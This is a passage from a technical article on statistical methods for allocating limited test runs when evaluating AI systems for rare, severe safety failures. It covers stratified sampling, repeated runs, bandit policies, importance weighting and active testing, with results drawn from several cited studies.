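Suppose the screen had flagged only two of the ten severe cases. The estimate would still be unbiased, because the unflagged cases are also sampled at random and weighted correctly. But its standard deviation would be about 24 with the 63–137 split and 28 with the even split, both worse than the 22 of a random draw, even though a screen that finds 20% of the severe cases in 5% of the pool is four times better than chance. An evaluator who ran only flagged cases would find 0.8 severe cases on average and have no evidence of the eight unflagged ones.

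Liu, Zou and colleagues ran into a similar problem when estimating how often each of 19 question-answering systems gave answers supported by the evidence it cited. They had 250 human labels for 1,000 answers. They grouped the answers into ten strata by an automatic judge's scores and gave more labels to strata where the judge seemed uncertain. Compared with proportional allocation, this reduced the squared error by as much as 49.5% in some cases and increased it by as much as 71.7% in others.

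In the worst case, the judge assigned near-certain probabilities that the answers in its top stratum were supported, so the rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to five. Human reviewers disagreed with the judge on 23% of those answers. When Liu, Zou and colleagues made the judges' probabilities more extreme, the error rose in 26 of 27 tests across this and other datasets. Making the probabilities less extreme reduced it in 20. An evaluator who doubts a screen should therefore move part of the way back to proportional allocation.

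Proportional allocation is a recommended starting point, but it does very little for rare failures. In the running pool, it selects 10 flagged and 190 unflagged runs, which include 0.2 severe cases on average. The estimated number of severe cases in the pool then has a standard deviation of 22.0, compared with 22.1 for a random draw. Proportional allocation removes the error that comes from differences between stratum averages. Here the averages are 1.6% for flagged runs and 0.02% for unflagged runs, both so close to zero that there is almost no such error to remove. Stratifying by score helped more on datasets of human preferences, where no outcome was rare and sampling without the strata had a squared error 7% to 62% higher than sampling with them.

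Pinterest's weighted draws have the same strengths and weaknesses. In a simulation with 10,000 draws, Dobi and colleagues made the risk score worse at separating violations from other content. The estimate stayed practically unbiased, but its confidence interval became up to 63% wider. Relying too much on a good score also widened the interval. Raising the score to the fourth power made it 2.9 times as wide as it was with the unchanged score, because a violation with a low score then had a tiny chance of being selected and a huge weight if it was.

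### A test on knowledge and reasoning

Neyman's rule needs to know how much results vary in each stratum, which nobody knows before the runs. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, estimate it with a smaller or weaker surrogate that answers every question ten times. They then calculate the *semantic entropy* of each question, which measures how much the ten answers differ in meaning:

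$$SE=-\sum_c q_c\log q_c$$

Here $q_c$ is the share of answers with meaning $c$. If all ten answers agree, the entropy is zero. Questions with zero entropy form one stratum, and the rest form four strata of equal size. The number of runs in each is proportional to

$$N_h\left(\sqrt{a_h(1-a_h)}+0.75\right)$$

where $a_h$ is the average share of the ten answers that match the most common one. Strata where the surrogate contradicts itself more often therefore get more runs for their size, and every stratum gets at least one.

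With 70 graded answers, the squared error was up to 28% lower than with a uniform random draw. Across four benchmarks, the method matched the accuracy of a random draw with 22.9% fewer graded answers on average. On a set of 3,000 exam questions, it needed 144 answers instead of 200. In a separate comparison on the same set, dividing runs proportionally among the strata reduced the squared error to 91.4% of a random draw's. The uneven allocation reduced it to 83.7%, close to the 82.8% of an ideal split based on the tested model's actual results. At a budget of 100, the method did better than this ideal split, so differences of a few points mean little.

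The benchmarks covered academic knowledge, scientific reasoning and questions about images but not rare harms, and the method would need changes to target them. The square root in the formula is at most 0.5, so adding 0.75 keeps the sampling rate in any stratum below 1.7 times the rate in any other. The running pool needs a ratio of almost nine. At 1.7, the flagged cases would get about 16 runs, and the evaluator would find 0.3 severe cases on average. Like other measures of uncertainty, semantic entropy would also give low priority to a case where the surrogate repeats the same dangerous answer every time.

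### An example from driving

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, combine several kinds of reserved test in one plan. They rank losses on seven levels, from a dissatisfied customer to a death, and treat injury and death as irreversible. They divide driving conditions into cells, such as a range of speeds on a wet road, and build the test set in four steps:

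1. Place tests at the boundaries between cells.
2. Add tests until every combination of levels of any two or three important factors occurs at least once.
3. Give each possible malfunction, such as swerving too late, a minimum number of tests.
4. Draw further tests at random to reduce the uncertainty in high-risk cells.

If an AI agent needs approval for payments above $1,000, boundary cases would be payments just below and just above that amount. Coverage might mean testing each tool at every permission level. The evaluator deliberately picks the tests in the first three steps, so each should count only for itself in an estimate. The tests drawn at random in the last step can also represent other cases.

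The last step does not quite match its description, because it selects conditions in proportion to the square root of how common they are, without accounting for severity or the chance of failure. A rare but deadly situation would therefore get few extra tests. Neyman's rule would instead multiply how common each cell is by how much the harm varies within it.

The plan also requires a precise result in every cell. Measuring the success rate in one cell to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes 185 of the 200 tests in the budget, according to Arab and colleagues' formula.

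Their case study avoided this problem because each simulation took little compute. Instead of using the four steps, they ran 1,880 simulations on dense grids for a truck blocking a junction. The main grid had 1,165 combinations of speed and time to collision. Only 22 of them (1.9%) were cases where the car could not avoid a crash but could soften it. A random draw of 25 combinations would have had a 62% chance of missing all 22. A coarse grid of 25 simulations also misplaced the boundary between avoidable and unavoidable crashes by up to half a second. With 200 expensive agent runs, an evaluator could not map such a boundary in full and would have to predict roughly where it lies and place tests there.

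## When should the budget shift during the evaluation, and when should a case be run again?

An evaluator who fixes the number of runs per stratum beforehand can't adjust to early results. The alternative is to use those results to decide whether later runs go to new cases or to cases already tried. A new case is usually the better use of a run until there is a reason to repeat particular cases. Choosing runs adaptively biases simple averages, so an evaluator who also wants an estimate has to keep more detailed records.

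### New cases or repeated runs

If a case fails with probability $p$ in each run, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $k$ runs is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

Each run of a case adds less than the one before to the chance of seeing it fail at least once. For a case that fails in a fifth of its runs, the first run adds 20 percentage points to that chance, the second adds 16 and the fifth adds about 8.

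Suppose 1% of the cases in a pool fail in a fifth of their runs and the rest never fail. An evaluator could divide 200 runs as follows.

| Cases | Runs per case | Failing cases selected on average | Chance that each one shows a failure | Failing cases revealed on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 2.0 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 100 | 2 | 1.0 | 36% | 0.36 |
| 40 | 5 | 0.4 | 67% | 0.27 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.2 | 89% | 0.18 |

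If the evaluator knows nothing else about the cases, running an untried case is at least as likely to reveal a new failure as rerunning one that has just passed. A case that has just passed is, if anything, less likely than an untried one to be among those that fail.

Breadth is also better for estimating an average. With $B$ runs in total and $k$ runs per case, the variance of an estimated failure rate is roughly

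$$\frac{k\,\sigma_b^2+\sigma_w^2}{B}$$

where $\sigma_b^2$ is the variance between the failure rates of different cases and $\sigma_w^2$ is the average variance between runs of the same case. This is smallest when $k$ is 1. (If preparing a new case costs much more than running it, some repetition may still be worthwhile.)

Information about particular cases can make it better to rerun a case than to try a new one. Suppose a surrogate picks out a few cases that each have a 10% chance of being a failing case, compared with 1% for the rest. After ten clean runs of one of these cases, the next run still has a 0.24% chance of failing, slightly more than the 0.20% chance for an untried ordinary case. The untried case becomes the better choice only after the eleventh clean run.

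Evaluators also need repeats to reach a verdict on each case, such as whether a system reliably refuses a given request. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) estimates that a single run misclassifies 7.6% of prompts, and recommends at least three runs per prompt for benchmarks and ten or more for deployment decisions. Even ten runs would have a 90% chance of missing a failure that occurs once in 100 runs. Repetition can also change how models compare, as *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) found with prompts based on AIR-Bench 2024.

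### Failures hidden behind clean runs

After running every case a few times, the evaluator must decide which of the cases that have not yet failed to run more. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, tested this on 5,694 AIR-Bench prompts with two small models. They ran each prompt five times, then another 150 times as a separate check.

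| | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers in 5 runs per prompt | 7.50% | 0.63% |
| Unsafe answers in 150 runs per prompt | 7.54% | 0.63% |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer in 5 runs | 771 | 84 |
| Prompts with an unsafe answer in 150 runs | 1,554 | 290 |
| Prompts that were clean in 5 runs | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Clean prompts that failed in the 150 runs | 790 (16.0%) | 214 (3.8%) |

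Five runs per prompt were enough to estimate the overall rate of unsafe answers, but they revealed only about half of the prompts that could make Qwen fail and fewer than a third of those that could make Gemma fail.

Broadwater and Broadwater then trained a classifier on the results of the five runs, using an embedding of each prompt and 35 features of its text, such as length and readability. They scored each prompt with a classifier trained on no prompts with the same intent. When they ranked the clean prompts by predicted risk, the top tenth contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with the 10% expected in a random tenth.

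A much simpler method, ranking each clean prompt by how many of its 20 most similar prompts had failed, did nearly as well as the classifier. It found 2.3 times as many hidden failures as chance for Qwen and 1.8 times for Gemma, compared with 2.5 and 1.9 for the classifier. Evidence from a smaller benchmark of 313 prompts is thin. Without a safety instruction, the top tenth contained three of Qwen's 21 hidden failures, while chance would give about two.

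Running each prompt in Qwen's top tenth 150 times takes about 74,000 runs and reveals 201 failing prompts, or one per 368 runs. The initial five runs per prompt revealed one per 37. An evaluator could save some runs by dropping each prompt after its first unsafe answer, but the difference in yield still supports covering the whole pool, if the budget allows, before running selected prompts many more times.

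### How many hidden failures are errors by the judge?

A language model judged whether each answer was unsafe. It agreed with a human on 80% of 200 answers, but of the 90 answers the model flagged, the human considered 17 safe. A single false alarm in 150 runs is enough to make a clean prompt count as a hidden failure. If the model wrongly flagged about 0.12% of safe answers at random, those errors alone would produce Qwen's 16%. A rate of 0.03% would be enough to produce Gemma's 3.8%.

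The judge's errors probably cluster on certain prompts rather than occurring at random. If 17 in 90 of all flagged answers were false alarms, they would make up about 1.4% of Qwen's answers. Spread randomly across the prompts, they would mark about 88% of them as failing at least once, but only 27% were marked that way. All 17 false alarms in the human check were answers that the judge had labelled as failing to disengage from a harmful task, which is harder to identify than openly harmful content.

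Clustered errors could still account for a large share of the hidden failures. They could also make the ranking look better than it is, because the classifier learned from the same judge and may partly predict its errors. But the judge also passed 23 of the 96 answers that the human considered unsafe, so it probably missed some real failures. A person could resolve much of this uncertainty by reading the flagged answers for the 201 prompts in Qwen's top tenth.

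### Following up a severe failure

The simple ranking worked well, which suggests that failing prompts tend to resemble one another. When severe cases also resemble one another, an evaluator can gain a lot by shifting the budget toward similar prompts after finding the first one.

In the running example's pool, a screen flags 500 cases, including eight of the ten severe ones. Suppose those eight are among 40 flagged cases that use the same tool, but the evaluator doesn't know the tool matters. A random 100 of the flagged cases have about an 83% chance of including at least one severe case. If one turns up, the evaluator runs the remaining flagged cases that use that tool, about 32 of them, and finds all eight severe cases. On average, this approach finds 6.7 severe cases in about 130 runs, compared with 3.2 in 200 random runs of flagged cases.

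If the severe cases were scattered instead, running the neighbours of a severe case would be no better than running other flagged cases. The evaluator can limit the loss by trying a few neighbours first. A severe failure that resembles none of the visible ones will rank low under any rule based on similarity, and three quarters of Qwen's hidden failures lay outside the top tenth of the ranking.

### Thompson sampling

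Following up on finds by hand becomes difficult when there are many cases and results vary between runs. Statisticians call choosing repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs a *multi-armed bandit* problem, after slot machines. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) applies a standard solution, *Thompson sampling*, to testing AI agents.

They first give each test scenario an impact score $I_i$, based on what the task involves:

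- 5 if it calls for an irreversible action
- 4 if it changes data and involves a payment or requires confirmation
- 3 if it changes data in some other way
- 1 if it only reads information

The program also keeps a *Beta distribution* for each scenario, which describes how plausible each possible failure probability is. It starts as Beta(1, 1), which treats all probabilities from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After each run, the program updates the two numbers:

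$$(\alpha_i,\beta_i)\leftarrow(\alpha_i+F,\ \beta_i+1-F)$$

where $F$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. To choose the next run, it draws a random failure probability $\tilde\theta_i$ from each scenario's distribution and picks the scenario with the highest $I_i\tilde\theta_i$. Scenarios that have failed often tend to get high draws. Untried ones sometimes do too, so the program keeps exploring.

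After an irreversible scenario has passed ten times, its failure rate has the distribution Beta(1, 11), with a mean of 1/12. Multiplying this by the scenario's impact of 5 gives 0.42, which is less than the 0.5 of an untried read-only scenario. Enough clean runs can therefore outweigh a high impact score.

The full version also predicts each scenario's failure probability with a regression fitted to all results so far. The regression uses 17 features known before the run, such as whether the task involves a payment, and its prediction counts as much as two runs of the scenario.

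Maji and Ghose Chowdhury tested the policy on 824 recorded runs of 70 airline customer-service scenarios, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the customer. They added up the impact scores of all failed runs and compared each total with the total for an oracle that knew every result beforehand.

| Method | 50 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs | 700 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 25% | 26% | 37% | 81% |
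| Impact times observed failure rate | 82% | 81% | 83% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling | 82% | 78% | 90% | 100% |
| Thompson sampling with features | 86% | 80% | 90% | 100% |

The second method is a simple rule that, 90% of the time, picks the scenario with the highest product of impact and observed failure rate, and otherwise picks one at random. It treats untried scenarios as if they always failed. At 50 runs, it achieved most of Thompson sampling's improvement over uniform allocation, so the gain came mainly from using impact scores and early results rather than from the choice of method. Thompson sampling was clearly better than the simple rule only at 300 and 500 runs.

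### What the bandit results leave open

The policy's total counts every failed run, including repeated failures of the same scenario. Based on the reported costs and failures per dollar, about 44 of its 50 runs failed, compared with about 22 under uniform allocation. But the uniform runs each tested a different scenario, so they found about 22 scenarios that fail. The policy's 44 failures could have come from far fewer scenarios, and the results don't include how many. For an evaluator who wants to know which scenarios can fail, uniform allocation may have done better.

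The evaluator could fix this by counting only the first failure of each scenario, or the first few if they need confirmation, and then moving on. Further runs of a failing scenario would then only measure how often it fails.

Impact scores also depend on the scenario, not on what happened in the run. An agent that fails a payment task by asking a needless question gets the same score of 4 or 5 as one that pays the wrong person. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury acknowledge that they cannot use their score to infer the severity of a new failure from the run itself.

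Both problems appear in the example pool. Suppose all 500 flagged cases, which include 192 mild failures and 8 severe ones, have the top impact score. The version without features would treat all 200 failures alike. Untried cases and cases that have failed once both often get draws near 1, but a case that has failed once is twice as likely as an untried one to get the highest draw. After 200 runs, the policy would have tried about 167 different cases and used the other 33 runs to repeat known failures. It would find about 2.7 severe cases on average, fewer than the 3.2 from running 200 different flagged cases once each.

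Finding failures in the airline data is also much easier than finding rare ones. About four in ten runs failed, and only 24 of the 70 scenarios never failed, so a policy could learn quickly where failures were. Instead of running the agent live, the policies drew from 6 to 17 recorded runs per scenario, which limited how many times a policy could repeat the same scenario. The 30 repetitions of the experiment reshuffled the same recordings, so the significance tests provide little evidence about how the policy would do on other tasks.

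### ProEval

Thompson sampling starts with little knowledge about each scenario. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *ProEval*, a study from Google DeepMind, instead begin with the results of earlier models. Their surrogate is a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives every case a predicted score and an uncertainty. After each run it updates the predictions for related cases as well. If $x$ is a case and $X$ the set of cases already run, with results $y$, the new prediction is

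$$\mu_t(x)=\mu(x)+k(x,X)\,K^{-1}\,(y-\mu(X))$$

Here $\mu$ is the earlier prediction, $k(x,X)$ measures how closely results on $x$ have followed results on the cases in $X$, and $K$ contains the same measure for each pair of cases in $X$, plus an allowance for noise.

To estimate an average, ProEval takes the mean of the predictions for all cases, a method called *Bayesian quadrature*. It runs the case that would most reduce the uncertainty of that mean. This choice depends on which cases have been run but not on their results, so the evaluator can select a whole batch beforehand. To find failures, ProEval runs the case with the most uncertain prediction among those that seem likely to fail, so earlier results do affect where the budget goes.

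The main version learns $\mu$ and $k$ from earlier models' scores on the same questions. Using 1% of each of nine benchmarks (7 to 20 questions), it estimated Gemini 2.5 Flash's failure rate with errors of 0.2 to 6.7 percentage points. Random samples of the same size had average errors of 4.0 to 10.8 points. Other methods needed 8 to 65 times as many questions to get within one point.

ProEval often needed only one or two answers to get that close, so most of the information must have come from the earlier models. Without earlier results on a benchmark, a version based on embeddings beat random sampling on six of the nine benchmarks and lost on three. On DICES, a set of safety ratings, it was off by 26 points, compared with 10 for a random sample.

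Huang and colleagues prove that their main estimate is unbiased if the new model's scores come from the same distribution as the earlier models' scores. In one test, learning from dissimilar models increased the error by up to 100 times. ProEval therefore groups models that behave alike and gives no estimate if the new model's group contains fewer than three.

A new kind of severe failure breaks this assumption, and the main version of ProEval is no better at finding it than clustering on past results. If every earlier model passed a case, its predicted failure score is zero, and so is its $k$ with every other case. Nothing in ProEval's calculation then favors running the case, and the prediction stays at zero even if the evaluator runs it and the new model fails. The versions based on embeddings don't rule out such cases.

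For failure discovery, Huang and colleagues used versions based on embeddings. In 100 runs with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 48% of the selected questions from a reasoning benchmark exposed a failure, compared with 17% of random ones. On school mathematics, the rates were 30% and 7%. The failures from selected questions were slightly less varied than those from random questions.

ProEval can also have another model write new questions that resemble likely failures. On mathematics, 28% of these questions exposed a failure, compared with 7% when the other model wrote questions without examples. Because the new questions were never in the pool, they can help find failures but can't count towards an estimate for the pool. All these tests scored answers as right or wrong. ProEval accepts severity scores, but how well it finds rare, severe failures is untested.

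### How adaptive choice biases an average

A policy that looks for failures will find more of them than a random draw would. In the airline test, about 87% of the policy's runs failed, compared with about 40% of the recorded runs. Maji and Ghose Chowdhury therefore recommend separate budgets for discovery and for unbiased estimates of reliability.

The bias also affects the failure rate of a single case, and its direction depends on the rule. Suppose a case fails in half of its runs.

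| Rule | Average observed failure rate |
|---|---|
| Run it twice, whatever happens | 50% |
| Run it once, and again only if it failed | 37.5% |
| Run it until it fails, at most twice | 62.5% |

Under the second rule, half of all evaluators see a pass, stop and record 0%. A quarter see two failures and record 100%, and a quarter see one of each and record 50%, for an average of 37.5%. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) explains that extra runs correct a high first result, but a low one stays uncorrected because the case is not run again. A policy that returns to failing cases can therefore make individual cases look safer than they are, even while it greatly overstates the overall failure rate.

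*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) proves that favouring options with high results biases their averages downward, while stopping or choosing an option because of high results biases them upward. Stopping at the first failure, or reporting the failure rate of the case that did worst, therefore tends to overstate the failure rate. When an evaluation also gives more runs to cases that have failed, the net bias can go either way.

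### Records that allow a correction

*Active Testing* (2021) shows how an evaluator can choose cases adaptively and still get an unbiased estimate for the pool. The evaluator picks each case at random, with higher probabilities for cases that a surrogate considers important, and then corrects for those probabilities. The correction, known as LURE, comes from *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (2021). In a pool of $N$ cases with a budget of $M$, it multiplies the result of the $m$th selected case by

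$$v_m=1-\frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{q_m-u_m}{q_m}$$

before averaging. Here $q_m$ is the probability that the rule gave this case at that step, and $u_m$ is the probability it would have had in a uniform draw from the cases still available. If the first case in the running pool was 50 times as likely to be selected as under a uniform draw, its $v_1$ is about 0.04. It then stands for about two cases in the pool instead of 50.

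The evaluator must record $q_m$ when selecting each case, because the surrogate and the list of remaining cases change after every run. The evaluator must also record the order of the selections, the cases still available at each step, and every result, including passes. The number of runs should be fixed beforehand, since stopping after a striking result would bring back the bias. LURE assumes each case is selected only once. An evaluator who wants repeats can decide in advance how often to run each selected case and use the average as its result.

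Every remaining case must have some chance of selection. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, ensure this by mixing the surrogate's probabilities with a uniform draw:

$$q_m(i)=(1-\varepsilon)\,q_m^{\text{surrogate}}(i)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\text{cases remaining}}$$

With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, every case keeps at least a tenth of the probability it would have under uniform sampling. A case at that minimum would still represent about 500 others, so one severe failure there would raise the estimated mean harm by about 5, which is over thirty times the pool's true mean harm.

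ProEval always runs the case with the best score, so its selections have no such probabilities. Its estimate therefore relies on the surrogate being right. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues point out that a surrogate's errors pass directly into estimates of this kind.

A simpler solution is to split the budget. The evaluator could draw 100 cases at random from fixed strata and base the estimate only on those, then use the other 100 runs to follow up whatever looks worst. The follow-up runs don't need selection probabilities because their results aren't included in the estimate.

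## How do weights change the estimate of safety?

An evaluator who gives extra runs to likely severe cases can't simply average the results. In the even split from earlier, 100 runs go to the 500 flagged cases and 100 to the other 9,500. On average, 40% of the flagged runs and 3.2% of the unflagged runs fail, so the unweighted failure rate is about 22%, when the true rate is 5%. Weights correct this, but they can let a single result dominate the estimate, and some weights depend on judgments that no test run can check.

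### One formula for three kinds of weight

The estimated mean harm is

$$\hat H=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\in S}\frac{1}{\pi_i}\;e_i\;s_i\;f_i$$

where $S$ is the set of selected cases, $N$ is the size of the pool, and $f_i$ is 1 if case $i$ failed and 0 if it passed. The other factors are the weights:

- $1/\pi_i$ is the sampling weight, with $\pi_i$ as the inclusion probability. In the even split, each flagged run stands for 5 cases and each unflagged run for 95.
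- $s_i$ is the severity weight, here 1 or 100. If the evaluator sets it to 1 for every failure, the formula gives the failure rate.
- $e_i$ is the exposure weight, which adjusts for how common this kind of case is in deployment. If the evaluator sets it to 1 for every case, the estimate describes the pool.

With sampling weights alone, the 40 flagged failures count as 200 and the three or so unflagged failures count as 300. The total is 500 failures in 10,000 cases, which matches the true failure rate of 5%. The plain average harm across the 200 results is typically far too high, with an expected value of 1.0. The weighted estimate has an expected value of 0.149, which is the true mean.

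*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) adds human grading to a formula of this kind. An automatic grader scores every selected answer, and people grade a random subset. For each answer in that subset, the difference between the human and automatic grades, divided by the answer's chance of human grading, corrects the automatic score. An exposure ratio then adjusts the result to deployment. The paper proves that this estimate is unbiased but leaves testing the version with chosen inputs to future work.

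The evaluator also has to decide what counts as one case. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) examined TS-Guard, a classifier that flags unsafe steps in an agent's work. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its alarms that are right with the share of unsafe steps it catches, was 0.902 when every step counted equally and 0.719 when every interaction did. Harmful interactions averaged 7.3 recorded steps and harmless ones 1.65, so harmful interactions made up 37% of all interactions but supplied 72% of the steps. The average of the guard's accuracy on safe cases and its accuracy on unsafe cases changed little (from 0.754 to 0.776), so most of the drop in F1 came from the different mix of safe and unsafe cases.

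### Why the estimate is right on average

Survey statisticians call this the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*. To see why it is unbiased, let $I_i$ be 1 if the procedure selects case $i$ and 0 if it doesn't, and write $y_i$ for $e_is_if_i$. Over all possible draws, the average of $I_i$ is $\pi_i$, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat H]=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\mathbb{E}[I_i]}{\pi_i}\,y_i=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}y_i$$

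The only requirement is that every case that could do harm has some chance of selection; the selections don't have to be independent of one another. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Less Is Better*, give the same proof for choosing training data and warn that small selection probabilities make the estimate highly variable.

The *self-normalised* form divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $N$:

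$$\tilde H=\frac{\sum_{i\in S}e_is_if_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i\in S}e_i/\pi_i}$$

In the even split, the sampling weights always add up to 10,000, so both forms give the same answer when there are no exposure weights. They differ when the sum of the weights varies from draw to draw. The self-normalised form has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows, but its estimate of mean harm never exceeds the worst result observed. It also works when the evaluator knows only relative exposure, for example that one kind of request is ten times as common as another.

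### Which cases should have the highest chance of selection

Some sets of inclusion probabilities give a much steadier estimate than others. Suppose the evaluator makes $n$ separate draws, each of which picks case $i$ with probability $q_i$, so that $\pi_i$ is about $nq_i$. If the case fails with probability $p_i$ and then does harm $s_i$, the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat H)=\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{e_i^2s_i^2p_i}{q_i}-H^2\right]$$

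Exposure and severity appear squared but $p_i$ does not, because $f_i$ is 0 or 1 and squaring it changes nothing. The evaluator can affect only the sum. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, and because the $q_i$ add up to 1,

$$\left(\sum_i e_is_i\sqrt{p_i}\right)^2\le\sum_i\frac{e_i^2s_i^2p_i}{q_i}$$

The two sides are equal only when each $q_i$ is proportional to $e_is_i\sqrt{p_i}$. Variance is therefore lowest when

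$$\pi_i\propto e_i\,s_i\sqrt{p_i}$$

*Importance sampling based active learning for parametric seismic fragility curve estimation* (2021) derives a more general version for estimating how likely a structure is to fail in an earthquake. This version multiplies exposure by the square root of the average squared loss, so it also covers cases where some failures do more harm than others.

The square root favours rare severe failures over common mild ones. Suppose one case always fails with harm 1, and another fails once in 100 runs with harm 100. Both have an expected harm of 1, but the rule makes the second ten times as likely to be selected. *Active Testing* proposes selecting cases in proportion to expected loss, which would give the two an equal chance. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues point out that the root-mean-square loss is the better choice when the outcome is unknown.

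In the running pool, selection by expected harm gives the flagged cases 133 of the 200 runs, and the estimate of mean harm has a standard deviation of 0.175. The square-root rule, like Neyman's, gives them 62 runs, which lowers the standard deviation to 0.139.

Exposure can shift test runs away from severe cases. If requests like the flagged ones were ten times rarer in use than in the pool, the rule would give them only 8 of the 200 runs. This split is the best for estimating harm in deployment, but it would find 0.17 severe cases on average, slightly fewer than a random draw.

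Nobody knows $p_i$ beforehand, and using the tested model's confidence instead is risky. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) found that doing so led to overconfidence, particularly where the model's probabilities were very high or very low.

### When one result counts for too much

In the even split, there is a 2% chance that the 100 unflagged runs include a severe failure. That failure would count as 95 severe cases, although the unflagged part of the pool contains only two. It would add 0.95 to estimated mean harm, which is over six times the true mean harm. In the other 98% of draws, the two unflagged severe cases add nothing to the estimate. The standard deviation of the estimate is 0.149, as large as the true mean harm.

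A quick check for uneven weights is the *effective sample size*, which survey statisticians credit to Leslie Kish:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_{i\in S}w_i\right)^2}{\sum_{i\in S}w_i^2}$$

With 100 weights of 5 and 100 of 95, the effective sample size is about 110. The 200 runs are therefore about as informative as 110 equally weighted ones, but only for a quantity unrelated to the weights. Failures are related to them, because both depend on whether a case was flagged. The even split estimates the failure rate as precisely as about 170 random runs would, and the number of severe cases as precisely as about 430. A low effective sample size is a reason to look for dominant weights, but it doesn't by itself mean that the design was bad.

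A few large weights can also dominate the estimate when the evaluator changes the system instead of the mix of cases. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) samples answers from an altered model that fails more often, which in one example produced 124 failures in 1,024 answers. It can then weight each failure by how likely the original model was to write it relative to the altered model. The resulting estimate is unbiased if the altered model can produce every failure the original can, but a few failures may account for most of the total weight. A sample of practical size may also miss failures that the altered model rarely writes, so the paper uses this estimate only as a cross-check.

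Debabrata Basu showed in a 1971 essay that an unbiased estimate can be absurd. A circus owner wants to know the total weight of his 50 elephants but can weigh only one. He plans to weigh Sambo, an elephant of average size, and multiply by 50. The circus statistician objects that this choice isn't random, and instead gives Sambo a 99% chance of being selected and each of the other 49 elephants a 1 in 4,900 chance.

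They draw Sambo, whose sampling weight is 100/99, so the estimated body weight of the whole herd is barely more than his own. If they had drawn Jumbo, the largest elephant, they would have multiplied his body weight by 4,900. No single draw gives a sensible estimate, even though the average over all possible draws is exactly right.

The statistician's mistake was to choose selection probabilities unrelated to the elephants' weights. The self-normalised form would have given a sensible estimate, because with a sample of one elephant the sampling weight cancels out and the estimate is 50 times that elephant's weight, as the owner had planned.

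Another remedy is to cap the weights. If the evaluator counts each unflagged run as 50 cases instead of 95, the standard deviation of the estimated number of severe cases falls from 15 to 9. The average estimate falls only slightly, from 10 to 9.1. But the same cap distorts the estimated failure rate more, lowering it from 5% to 3.6%, because most ordinary failures are among the unflagged cases. If the evaluator divides by the sum of the capped weights instead, the estimated rate is 6.5%.

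Capping is also most harmful when the screen has failed. If the screen flagged only two of the ten severe cases, the same cap would lower the average estimate to 6.2 severe cases. The evaluator should set the cap before seeing any results, so that it can't be chosen to lower an unwelcome estimate, and should also report the uncapped estimate.

It is usually better to prevent extreme weights by raising the minimum chance of selection. This uses some runs on cases that look safe but adds no bias.

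### Why group sizes are not sampling weights

With a fixed starting point, standard clustering and farthest-point selection involve no randomness, so every inclusion probability is 1 or 0. The Horvitz–Thompson formula would give every selected case a weight of 1 and could not account for the unselected cases.

*On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* shows that if a procedure can never select certain cases, even a corrected estimate is too low on average by the total loss on those cases divided by the size of the pool. If the procedure can never select the ten severe cases, the estimated mean harm is 0.049 on average, no matter how many runs the evaluator makes.

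Weighting each result by its group's size assumes that all cases in a group cause the same harm. That may be reasonable if nearby cases have behaved alike in the past, but running only one case per group can't confirm it.

The evaluator can remove the assumption by running a random member of each group instead of the most central one. Each member of a group of 50 then has a 2% chance of selection, so the group-size weight of 50 is also the sampling weight, and the estimate is unbiased even if the groups are poor. A random member is less typical than the central one, so the estimate may be noisier when the groups are good.

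For farthest-point selection, the evaluator can mix in uniform draws, as in adaptive testing. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* also suggests turning the scores that would otherwise fix the choice into probabilities, so that the highest-scoring case is the most likely pick but not a certain one.

### What active testing has achieved

The active-testing correction LURE, described in the previous section, extends these ideas to probabilities that change after every result. Its weights average 1 at every step, and they all equal 1 if the evaluator runs the entire pool.

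In principle, a weighted estimate could need only one run. If the evaluator knew the harm of every case and selected cases in proportion to it, a severe failure would be 100 times as likely to be drawn as a mild one and would have a hundredth of the weight. The estimate would then be exactly 0.149 whichever case was drawn. The closer the surrogate's predictions are to the true harm, the less the estimate varies between samples.

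*Active Testing* found that, for image classifiers, its method needed about a quarter as many labels as uniform sampling to reach the same precision on simpler image sets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, which has 100 kinds of object. Without the correction, the estimates of the model's error were clearly too high.

Active testing did worse than uniform sampling when one network served as its own surrogate. Using a group of separately trained networks as the surrogate worked much better, partly because the group identified most of the tested model's high-confidence mistakes. A surrogate for rare severe failures would also have to differ from the tested system, or it would miss the same failures.

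*Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen and colleagues, 2025) made the method practical for larger models by giving the surrogate a few labelled examples in its prompt and never retraining it. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters could guide the testing of a model ten times its size. On four text-classification tasks with budgets of up to 400 labels, the method reduced error by a median of 32% compared with uniform sampling. The advantage mostly held on the harder MMLU questions. But Liu, Liu and colleagues found that active-testing weights did not beat uniform sampling on their tasks.

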